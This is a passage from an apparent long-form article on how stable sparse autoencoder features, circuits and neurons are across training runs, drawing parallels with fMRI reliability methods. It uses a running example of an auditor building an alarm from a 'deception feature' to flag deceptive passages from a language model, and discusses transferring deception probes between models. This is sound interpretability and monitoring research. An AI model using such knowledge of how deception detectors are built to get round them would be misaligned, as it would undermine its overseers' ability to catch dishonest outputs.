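The type of SAE also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same dictionary size. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces.

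| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Activity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

SAEs with the original activity penalty have almost no unstable features, but they reconstruct the activations less well. Among TopK SAEs, those that reconstruct better are less stable. But JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, match the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features.

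Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less repeatable than those with an activity penalty, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, don't resolve the conflict but relay one possible explanation, that the studies had different numbers of dead features, which never fire. Training doesn't push a dead feature towards the same direction in every run, so the result depends on whether the researcher counts dead features.

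### What stable and unstable features do

A match rate weights every feature equally, but some features matter far more than others. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by deleting features from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on about 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still hardly changed the explained variance, and it made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next token. Deleting the stable features did much more damage.

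Unstable features often respond to spelling, such as words containing "cran" or surnames starting with "Hart", while stable ones more often respond to a phrase or a meaning, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

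Most of what an SAE captures about GPT-2 therefore repeats. This is less reassuring for someone interested in one rare feature, because the deletion tests measure average effects over ordinary text. A feature that fires on only a few deceptive passages could matter a great deal in those passages, even if deleting it barely changes the average.

The unstable features can also capture real structure. Suppose the activations for several related spelling patterns lie in one plane. One SAE might place two features in that plane at 0 and 100 degrees, and another at 50 and 150 degrees. Both pairs span the same plane, but each feature is at least 50 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of at most 0.64, so none of them match.

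Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features captured the unstable features of the other SAEs almost as well as those SAEs' own main directions did. But by their measure, the shared region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable features, so knowing that a feature lies in it doesn't narrow down the feature's direction very much.

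Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. New SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost every time, but those from the plane only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that crowding features into a plane is enough to make them unstable. As they say, it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

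### Good reconstruction with different features

More training data raises the match rate, but much more slowly than it improves reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted matches using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, and also recorded a weaker kind of agreement, in which a feature has the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, however dissimilar the two features are.

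They tested reconstruction by replacing the real activations with the SAE's output and measuring how much of its ability to predict text the model kept. A score of 1 matches the original model, and 0 matches the model with those activations set to zero. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using a version of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of tokens. The last column averages over several SAE configurations.

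| Training tokens | Same partner | Strict match | Prediction score below the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 0.007 |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 0.002 |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 0.002 |

After 5 million tokens, the SAE preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, although only one feature in 45 was a strict match. Between 25 and 50 million tokens, the prediction score barely changed, while the strict match rate rose by 12 percentage points. The pattern was similar in two other models, with the strict match rate rising from 1.1% to 18.2% on Qwen3-8B and from 1.7% to 14.9% on Pythia-160M.

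These rates compare a small-data SAE with a large-data one, so they don't measure agreement between two seeds. The two SAEs may even have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of matched features, from another type of SAE, and in two of the pairs the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If they were the same, some of the agreement in the "same partner" column comes from those shared weights, and SAEs with different seeds might agree less.

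The result resembles one in fMRI, where group maps repeat well but individual scores often don't. In both fields, it is a mistake to judge one part by the quality of the whole.

Group maps and SAE reconstructions repeat for different reasons, though. A group map repeats because averaging partly cancels each volunteer's random errors. SAE features don't average out this way. Reconstruction repeats because the training loss directly rewards it, and many different dictionaries can achieve it. Scanning the same person more often makes a noisy fMRI score more reliable because that person has a stable average that the measurements approach. An SAE feature may have no such stable value. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on small and large datasets converge as the data grow, but only under conditions that include there being a single best dictionary.

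Another reason individual fMRI scores are unreliable is that people are so alike, but feature matching has no equivalent problem. If anything, similar features make a match easier to find. Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary reappeared more often than isolated ones. They had expected these features to be less stable, because an SAE could divide up a crowded region in many ways.

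### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point the same way and fire on different inputs. A researcher who plans to delete a feature, or use it to control a model, needs to know whether its match would do the same job. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li deleted a feature found by one SAE, recorded how the model's output changed, and then did the same with the matched feature from an SAE with another seed. If $\delta_1$ is the first change and $\delta_2$ the second, the error is

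$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta_2 - \delta_1\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_1\|^2}$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings. The pass rate was 12% in an early layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. When Li paired features with the matches of other features, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the successes were not due to chance.

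Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs above 0.7 failed. In the early layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 such pairs did. The reason is easiest to see at the layer where the deletion takes place. Let $c$ be the cosine of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two features' activations across the images, and $r$ the overall strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The error at that layer is

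$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Suppose the two features are equally strong ($r = 1$) and both cosines are 0.9, which most researchers would call an excellent match. The error is 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, so the pair fails. Whatever the features' strengths, the error can't be lower than $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair can pass only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails even if its activation cosine is 1.

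Comparing features at this layer predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It also takes much less compute because it doesn't require running the model's later layers. On the early DINOv2 layer, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test.

Li chose the tolerance of 0.25, and a less demanding use of a feature could reasonably allow more error. Li's results also come from image models, with SAEs trained on only 4,000 images. The nearest evidence for language models is more encouraging. In Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while each feature's second-best match had a correlation close to zero. Matched features in that model usually fire on the same tokens. But at an activation cosine of 0.90, a pair would need a decoder cosine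 of about 0.96 to pass a test like Li's. Researchers who count matches at 0.7 are therefore probably overstating how many features are interchangeable.

### Changes to training

Training for longer is the simplest way to get more repeatable features, but the gains level off. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens of text, and the share of unstable features fell at first, then settled at about 8%. More data also won't help if an SAE's other settings are wrong for the model. Lim and colleagues found that on Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable across three seeds after a billion tokens when 64 could be active at once. When 256 could be active, the share was 3%, and it had stayed near zero throughout training.

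Another approach adds a penalty on the sum of the SAE's squared weights. SAEs usually penalise or limit activity, which leaves many dictionaries that are about equally good, and the added penalty favours some of them over others. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tests this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among features that remained in use, the share that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

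However, the penalty also removed about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in the setting Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely. The number of repeatable features perhaps doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), while the number of unrepeatable ones fell from around 16,000 to 1,100. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare their results with an ordinary SAE of that size.

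They also tested whether adding a feature's direction to the model's activations pushed its text towards the concept in the feature's description. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But they left out 115 of the 300 features they sampled from the penalised SAE because those had no usable description. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%, a much smaller improvement.

Anchored dictionaries restrict the directions features can take. Fel and colleagues proposed one for image models in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In practice, a clustering algorithm first picks out typical activations, and training starts from those. The resulting dictionaries were very similar from run to run.

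Brzozowski and Chung showed that the similarity came from the starting point. The clustering gave the same answer every time, so the two runs began with identical decoder directions and stayed close to each other. When Brzozowski and Chung gave anchored SAEs random starting weights on Pythia-160M, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from a feature to its nearest counterpart was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs, also with random starts, had reached about 0.17, which suggests that anchoring slowed agreement down.

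They also found a flaw in the measurement. Activations in a language model often share a large common component, so directions near the mean activation all look alike. The average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.36, but fell to almost zero when they subtracted the mean activation. Any method that keeps features close to the mean will therefore look more repeatable than it is.

A shared starting point can also mislead researchers using other methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its widely used public collection, had the same seed. An earlier study had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection. Paulo and Belrose think the study's good results probably depended on the shared seed.

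### Icasso and pooling across seeds

Neuroimagers who break scans down into components have to match those components between analyses, a step that simply rescanning a volunteer doesn't require. Independent component analysis (ICA) describes an fMRI recording as a sum of brain maps, each with its own time course, and chooses maps that are as statistically independent as possible. It needs no information about what the volunteer was doing. However, *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* notes that some popular ICA algorithms give different results when researchers rerun them on the same data.

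In 2004 Himberg and colleagues published a remedy called Icasso, which runs the analysis many times and groups the resulting components into clusters by similarity. A component that appears in nearly the same form in every run produces a tight cluster, while the copies of one that depends on the starting point are scattered. *Dynamic interactions of the cortical networks during thought suppression* describes a typical procedure of ten runs with 30 components each, where every run has random starting conditions and a resampled version of the data.

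Each cluster gets a quality score, which is 1 when the component is identical in every run. Researchers often require a score above 0.8, according to *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*. They can then keep the most central member of each cluster as the final component, as *Sequential fear generalization and network connectivity in trauma exposed humans* did after fifty runs.

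Icasso is a closer precedent for SAEs than test–retest scanning is, because it can repeat the decomposition on the same data, as an SAE retest does. It can also resample the data as well as change the starting point, which makes it more demanding in that respect than the usual SAE retest. It produces tens of components rather than tens of thousands, so a researcher can look at every cluster.

Gerasimov and colleagues built something similar for SAEs. They pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that had reappeared most often. They used these as the starting dictionary for a new SAE and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, even when the pool came from a modest number of runs. Its feature descriptions also scored higher (0.850 against 0.818),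 but it did slightly worse on two tests of whether deleting features changes one behaviour and leaves others alone.

Of these remedies, pooling has the best evidence, because it raises stability without worsening reconstruction. However, some features drifted back towards less repeatable directions during the final training, apparently because those directions help with reconstruction. Pooling is also limited to features that the separate runs have found. If a rare concept gets a different direction in every run, its features will all score low and the pooled dictionary will leave them out.

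Repeated runs don't always give a stable answer in neuroimaging either. *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks* applied Icasso four times to recordings of the brain's magnetic fields to find which frequency band best matched each network known from fMRI. The best match varied so much between repetitions that the choice of band seemed arbitrary.

### A retest for the deception feature

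If the auditor's SAE resembles those on GPT-2, a feature picked at random has about a 75% chance of turning up in the next run. The deception feature's chance may be higher, because its label describes a meaning rather than a spelling, and such features tend to be more stable. But it may be lower, because the feature probably fires rarely in ordinary text, as unstable features tend to do.

Before starting more training runs, the auditor could use a check that takes less compute. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single SAE, such as how often a feature fires and how close its ten nearest neighbours are. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. They had excluded features that matched in some runs but not others, which made the task easier. When they fitted the method on a Pythia model and applied it to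 GPT-2, the figure was 77%. That is accurate enough for choosing between candidate features, but not for approving one for use in an alarm.

To estimate how often a feature reappears, an auditor needs to train new SAEs with different random seeds. If ten new runs all contain a match, the probability that the feature reappears is above 0.74 with 95% confidence, because a feature with a probability of 0.74 would match in all ten runs only about 5% of the time. If only two of the ten runs contain a match, an alarm based on the feature depends on which seed was used.

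However, the auditor's alarm uses the feature's activation, not its decoder direction. So the auditor should run each matched feature on a fresh set of honest and deceptive passages and check whether the alarms go off on the same ones. If the auditor later wants to delete the feature to make the model more honest, the decoder direction does matter, and a test like Li's is the right one.

Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability across seeds as a practical filter for SAE features, and it works best for the auditor as a reason to reject a feature. A feature that fails might still point to something real that each SAE divides up differently. In that case, the auditor could train a probe directly on the activations instead of looking for a single feature. A standard linear probe with a small penalty on its weights has only one best solution for a given set of passages, so the result depends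 on the choice of passages but not on the seed.

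## When the data allow more than one decomposition

Training on more data resolves some disagreements between runs but not others. If two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differ because a limited sample of text leaves the best features uncertain, a larger sample should make them more similar, much as extra scans make a noisy fMRI score more reliable. But if several sets of features describe the model's activations equally well, more text of the same kind won't help us choose between them. Statisticians call this lack of a unique answer non-identifiability.

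### Different parameters, same observations

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give the standard definition. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each possible value of the unknown parameters $\theta$. The model is identifiable if different parameters always imply different distributions of observations:

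$$\theta \neq \theta' \implies P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

Suppose someone weighs two parcels together many times, on a scale with some random error, to estimate two parameters, the weight of each parcel. A thousand weighings will give a very precise total, say 10 kg, but parcels of 3 and 7 kg would give the same readings as parcels of 4 and 6 kg. The separate weights are therefore not identifiable, although their total is. More weighings of both parcels together wouldn't change this, but weighing one parcel alone, even once, would make it possible to estimate each weight.

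SAE features are never identifiable in the strictest sense, because shuffling their order changes nothing, so researchers require only that they be unique apart from order. SAE training minimises a loss instead of fitting a probability distribution, so the question is whether only one dictionary has the lowest loss given unlimited data.

### Two dictionaries for six activations

Take six activations in a plane, each of length 1, spaced 60 degrees apart around a circle and equally common. Dictionary A has three features, which point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

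$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad a_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

Dictionary B has the three opposite directions, $b_1 = -a_1$, $b_2 = -a_2$ and $b_3 = -a_3$. Strengths can't be negative, so we can't replace a feature in one dictionary with its opposite in the other by reversing the sign of its strength.

| Angle | Activation | Rebuilt from A | Rebuilt from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | $a_1$ | $b_2 + b_3$ |
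| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | $a_1 + a_2$ | $b_3$ |
| 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | $a_2$ | $b_1 + b_3$ |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | $a_2 + a_3$ | $b_1$ |
| 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | $a_3$ | $b_1 + b_2$ |
| 300° | (0.5, −0.87) | $a_1 + a_3$ | $b_2$ |

Both dictionaries rebuild all six activations exactly. Each uses nine active features across the six, all with a strength of 1, so the activity penalty is also the same. A dictionary turned halfway between A and B does worse because it needs twelve active features, with a total strength of 10.4.

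Every feature of A is at least 60 degrees from every feature of B (a cosine of at most 0.5), so the match rate at the usual cutoff of 0.7 is zero. The features would also get different labels. For example, $a_1$ fires at 0, 60 and 300 degrees, while $b_3$, one of its two nearest counterparts, fires at 0, 60 and 120.

A real SAE's encoder couldn't produce exactly these strengths, but the two dictionaries would still fit equally well. Rotating the plane by 180 degrees swaps the dictionaries and leaves the set of activations unchanged, so any encoder for A has a rotated counterpart that works just as well for B. Adding more activations from the same six directions, in equal numbers, wouldn't make either dictionary fit better than the other. The random starting weights determine which dictionary training reaches.

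A different kind of evidence could settle the question, as weighing one parcel alone did. For example, a patching experiment could show that the model's next layer responds only to the activations at 0, 60 and 300 degrees. If it did, A would be the better description of what the model uses.

### When more data is enough

Ghosh and colleagues worked out what would have to be true for SAEs trained on different amounts of data to end up with the same features. They compare an SAE trained on a whole sample with one trained on a random fraction of it, and define the distance between the two dictionaries as

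$$d_D = \min_{P} \|D - D'P\|_F$$

The columns of $D$ and $D'$ are the decoder directions, scaled to length 1. The matrix $P$ reorders the features of the second SAE, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared differences. A second distance does the same for the encoder directions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that both distances shrink to zero as the sample grows, provided that four conditions hold:

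1. Both runs minimise the same loss on the same mix of activations, with the same architecture and settings.
2. As the sample grows, the loss on the sample approaches the loss over all possible activations, for every candidate SAE at once.
3. Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss that the sample allows.
4. All SAEs with the lowest loss over all possible activations have the same features, apart from their order, and any other set of features is clearly worse.

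The first three conditions bring each SAE close to a solution with the lowest loss, and the fourth leaves only one such solution, so the two SAEs must be close to each other.

A researcher can arrange the first condition, and random sampling normally satisfies the second. Choosing activations for their diversity, which Ghosh and colleagues also tried, violates the second condition because it changes the mix of activations. The third condition is more doubtful because an SAE's loss can have many low points, training can stop at one that isn't the lowest, and no practical check can prove that a run reached the lowest.

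The fourth condition fails for A and B. It also fails whenever the best dictionary includes a dead feature, whose direction has no effect on the loss.

The theorem doesn't depend on the seed, so if all four conditions held, SAEs with different seeds would also converge. Some features on GPT-2 still failed to reappear after 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the third or fourth condition fails there. But the theorem gives no rate, so convergence might just be very slow. Comparing the final losses would help distinguish these explanations. If one run has a clearly lower loss, the other got stuck, and better training might fix it. If the losses are practically equal, the two solutions are probably tied.

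### Larger dictionaries

Besides choosing between tied dictionaries of the same size, the researcher has to choose the size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

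To test whether an SAE's features are complete, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. When they added features from the second smallest SAE to the smallest, those with no close counterpart in the smallest (defined as a cosine similarity above 0.7) tended to improve the reconstruction. The smallest SAE had therefore missed some information altogether, and the same was true of larger ones.

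One study tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE often split one feature into several meaningful ones. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Leask and colleagues attribute these compound features to the pressure for sparsity. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination and activate only "blue square". If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the single feature reduces the activity penalty from 2 to 1.41 (the length of their sum), and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore pushes a large dictionary towards the nine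 combinations, although the network itself represents six values.

Making a dictionary larger thus seems to make it more complete and less atomic. With A and B, for example, six features, one for each activation, would break the tie and cut the total activity from 9 to 6, but the plane they describe has only two dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly concludes that, for any concept that fills several dimensions, the standard SAE loss favours extra directions inside the concept's subspace over a basis, the smallest set of directions that spans it.

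### Concepts without separate parts

The colours and shapes in that example come as a list, but the days of the week run in a cycle and temperature varies continuously, so it's less obvious what their features should be. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how the open model Llama 3.1 8B represents such concepts. The activations for days, years, ages, colours and temperatures lay along smooth curves or surfaces. These shapes also affect what the model does. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from its typical position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the model's answers changed gradually too.

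An SAE can represent a circle of weekdays with a few features that span the circle's plane and jointly represent each day, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It can also spread many features around the circle, each firing on one stretch of it, which they call tiling. In either arrangement, if the circle is perfectly even and the features are evenly spaced, rotating all the features by 20 degrees gives another set that works equally well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can explain why features change from run to run, because different starting weights lead to different valid decompositions.

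They trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations, using 500 million tokens, and found neither arrangement in a clean form. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the dimensions it occupied, and the features overlapped. Among the features that represented years, some responded to the last digit, so they fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

This is good evidence that real models contain structures with several valid descriptions. It is less clear how much seed dependence such structures cause. Real concepts are seldom evenly spaced, and if Saturday and Sunday sit apart from the working days, some placements of features will fit slightly better than others. In addition, many of the features that did not reappear in GPT-2 responded to spelling, which isn't an obvious candidate for a smooth curve.

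### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Circuits have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible explanation and count the alternatives. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A common strategy is to look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each had about 536 interpretations on average, which makes roughly 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Some of these arise because XOR can be written either as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Others arise because either a neuron's high activation or its low one could stand for "true".

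The opposite strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and searches the network for places that could carry out its steps. Using it, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches. They also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it tests a circuit less severely than a realistic task would. A large model faces far more varied inputs, but it also has vastly more components, and so more possible circuits than anyone can enumerate. A researcher could narrow the candidates by, for example, accepting only the smallest circuit. That choice would be based on a preference for simple explanations, which may be sensible, rather than on the network's behaviour.

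Experiments that intervene on a model don't always help. In their later paper, Méloux and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to overdetermination, where several pathways can each produce the behaviour on their own. A researcher who switches off one pathway may see no change, because another still produces the behaviour.

Interventions can be ambiguous too. Researchers often push a model towards a trait, such as politeness, by adding a fixed direction called a steering vector to its activations. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that under realistic conditions many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. For example, if a direction has no effect on later layers, adding any amount of it to the steering vector makes no difference. The paper also shows that the vector can be uniquely determined under extra assumptions,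 such as sparsity or consistency across several settings. Researchers would still need to check whether those assumptions hold for the model.

### Subspaces and purposes

Some researchers respond by making weaker claims. Dictionaries A and B have no features in common, but they span the same plane, so a researcher could report only the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fill a reproducible region of GPT-2's activation space, which supports this approach.

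To use it, a researcher has to know which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping features by similar direction worked poorly, because features that cover different parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. Grouping them by whether they fire together, or consistently don't, worked better. A method based on this recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still describe grouping features after the fact as a workaround.

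A subspace is also less informative than a feature. The auditor's alarm needs a rule that classifies each passage as honest or deceptive, and a plane that contains both kinds doesn't provide one.

Another response is to accept that several descriptions can be correct and choose between them by purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position on circuits, that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or let someone control it.

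Even when the data allow more than one decomposition, new data may rule some out. Two explanations can fit every input tested so far and still disagree about new ones. At least one of them is then wrong, and a researcher can find out which by running the model on the new inputs. If the deception features from two SAEs set off the alarm on different passages, the auditor should read those passages.

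This seems the better response for most practical work, but it gives up on finding the parts the model computes with, which many researchers wanted to do. A feature that is good enough for an alarm may not be one of those parts.

### The network's own neurons

Researchers can avoid choosing a dictionary by analyzing neurons, which training has already fixed. Neurons also aren't arbitrary axes, because a network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Mixing their values before that step would change what the network computes.

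A unique set of units is easy to get, though. If researchers all agreed to use seed 1 for their SAEs, they would get the same features, but the choice of seed would be arbitrary. The case for neurons therefore depends on whether they are also meaningful. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

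Cammarata thinks that most of the apparent mixtures develop from a single concept during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the inputs unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata's explanation for the famous neuron for cats and cars is that it responds to a V shape common to both.

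Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on how strictly one defines a single job. The same news item reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence from a larger Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In a comparison with random text, written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

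That model may be an unusually favourable case. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token, while the largest had to keep 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons someone would have to read still rises steeply.

Shone and Dunlap add that a neuron's contribution to the output means roughly the same thing across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. Researchers who choose neurons as their units of analysis therefore know which units to examine, but several subsets of neurons could still account for the same behaviour, as in the XOR network.

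### From one model to another

The neurons of one model are fixed, but they depend on the random seed used in training. Researchers can ignore this when they make claims about one deployed model, but not when they make claims about language models in general. An auditor who hopes to use the same alarm on next year's model can't ignore it either.

Like SAE features, neurons come in an arbitrary order, so researchers must pair them before comparing two models. Even with the best pairing, most neurons seem to lack a counterpart. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs across models. GPT-2 is old and small, and newer models may agree more. Gurnee and colleagues also compared when neurons fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap would look at what neurons contribute. Still, this result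 makes it risky to assume that a neuron found in one model exists in another.

Matching is much easier when one model was finetuned from another. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several finetuned models with the same neuron in the original, and found that finetuning reused functions the neurons already had. Finetuning starts from the original weights, so this result doesn't tell us whether neurons would match between two models trained from scratch.

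Neuroimagers face this problem whenever they compare two people. They can line up two brains by their anatomy, but voxels in the same place often respond differently. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment, which gives up on matching voxels. Volunteers watch the same film in the scanner, and each person's data form a table $X$, with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel. The method then looks for the rotation $R$ that brings one person's table as close as possible to another's:

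$$\min_R \|X_1 - X_2 R\|^2$$

Suppose two voxels in one brain respond to a face with (3, 1) and to a house with (1, 3), and two voxels in another brain respond with (−1, 3) and (−3, 1). The second voxel responds more to houses in the first brain and more to faces in the second, so matching by position fails. But a 90-degree rotation turns the first brain's responses exactly into the second's. This works because the responses to the face and the house are equally far apart in both brains, and rotation preserves distances.

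Haxby and colleagues tested the method by using other people's aligned data to identify what a volunteer was seeing. This worked as well as using the volunteer's own data, and much better than using other people's data aligned by anatomy.

Hyperalignment gets this result by allowing the axes to rotate. Rotating the whole common space gives an equally good one, so no single axis has a meaning of its own. In this respect it resembles reporting a plane instead of dictionary A or B. It would do little for two SAEs trained on the same model, which already share an activation space and differ only in the directions they pick out. It would also mix neurons together, and the case for treating neurons as natural units depends on keeping the original axes.

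The same idea is promising, however, for two separately trained models. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an interpretation of a task, rather than whether their individual parts match. An auditor could run an old and a new model on the same text, fit a map between their activations, and use it to transfer the direction of a deception probe from the old model to the new one. A rotation in 768 dimensions has almost 300,000 free parameters, so a close fit on the text used to find it would be little evidence that the probe still works. The auditor would have to test the transferred probe on honest and deceptive passages not used in the fit.

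## How results change with the analyst's choices

When several decompositions fit the same data, the analysis settings often determine which one a researcher reports. A researcher looking for a circuit has to decide what counts as switching off a component and how many connections to keep, much as a neuroimager has to decide how much to blur the images and how to correct for head movement. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among defensible options like these, and it becomes a problem when the options lead to different results.

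Flexibility in analysis differs from fraud because nobody invents data and each option would satisfy a careful reviewer. It also differs from sampling noise, which comes from scanning one group of 20 volunteers rather than another. A larger sample reduces that noise, but two analyses of the same data may keep disagreeing however large the sample is, because they measure slightly different things.

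### How one honest test can mislead

A test at the 5% significance level should give a false positive in 5% of studies where there is no effect. An analyst can break this guarantee by running twenty analyses and reporting the best one, but it can also fail when the analyst runs a single test in good faith.

Suppose the amygdala responds equally to faces and shapes. An analyst plots the data before testing and sees no clear pattern. The analyst suspects head movement, excludes everyone who moved more than two millimetres, and runs one test. If the plot had shown the expected response to faces, the analyst would have kept everyone. Both rules are common, and the analyst never compares the results they produce.

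Call the two analyses A and B, and suppose each gives a false positive in 5% of studies, with both doing so in 3%. An analyst who always uses A has an error rate of 5%. If the look of the data always leads the analyst to whichever analysis will give a significant result, the rate is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = 5\% + 5\% - 3\% = 7\%$$

A real analyst's choices depend less on the results, so the false-positive rate would fall between 5% and 7%. But real studies involve many choices, and with ten analyses whose errors were unrelated, the rate could reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths.

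Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, argues that flexibility raises false positives only when researchers report their analyses selectively, which they may do unintentionally. The amygdala example fits this claim only if "selectively" is read broadly, because the analyst ran one test and reported it, but would have run a different test on different data. Requiring researchers to disclose every analysis they ran would not reveal this problem, but fixing the analysis plan before seeing the data would prevent it.

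A researcher who tries a few settings and stops at the first circuit that makes sense can also raise the chance of a false finding, even though most claims about circuits and features come without a significance test and so have no 5% error rate to inflate.

### Thousands of maps from one experiment

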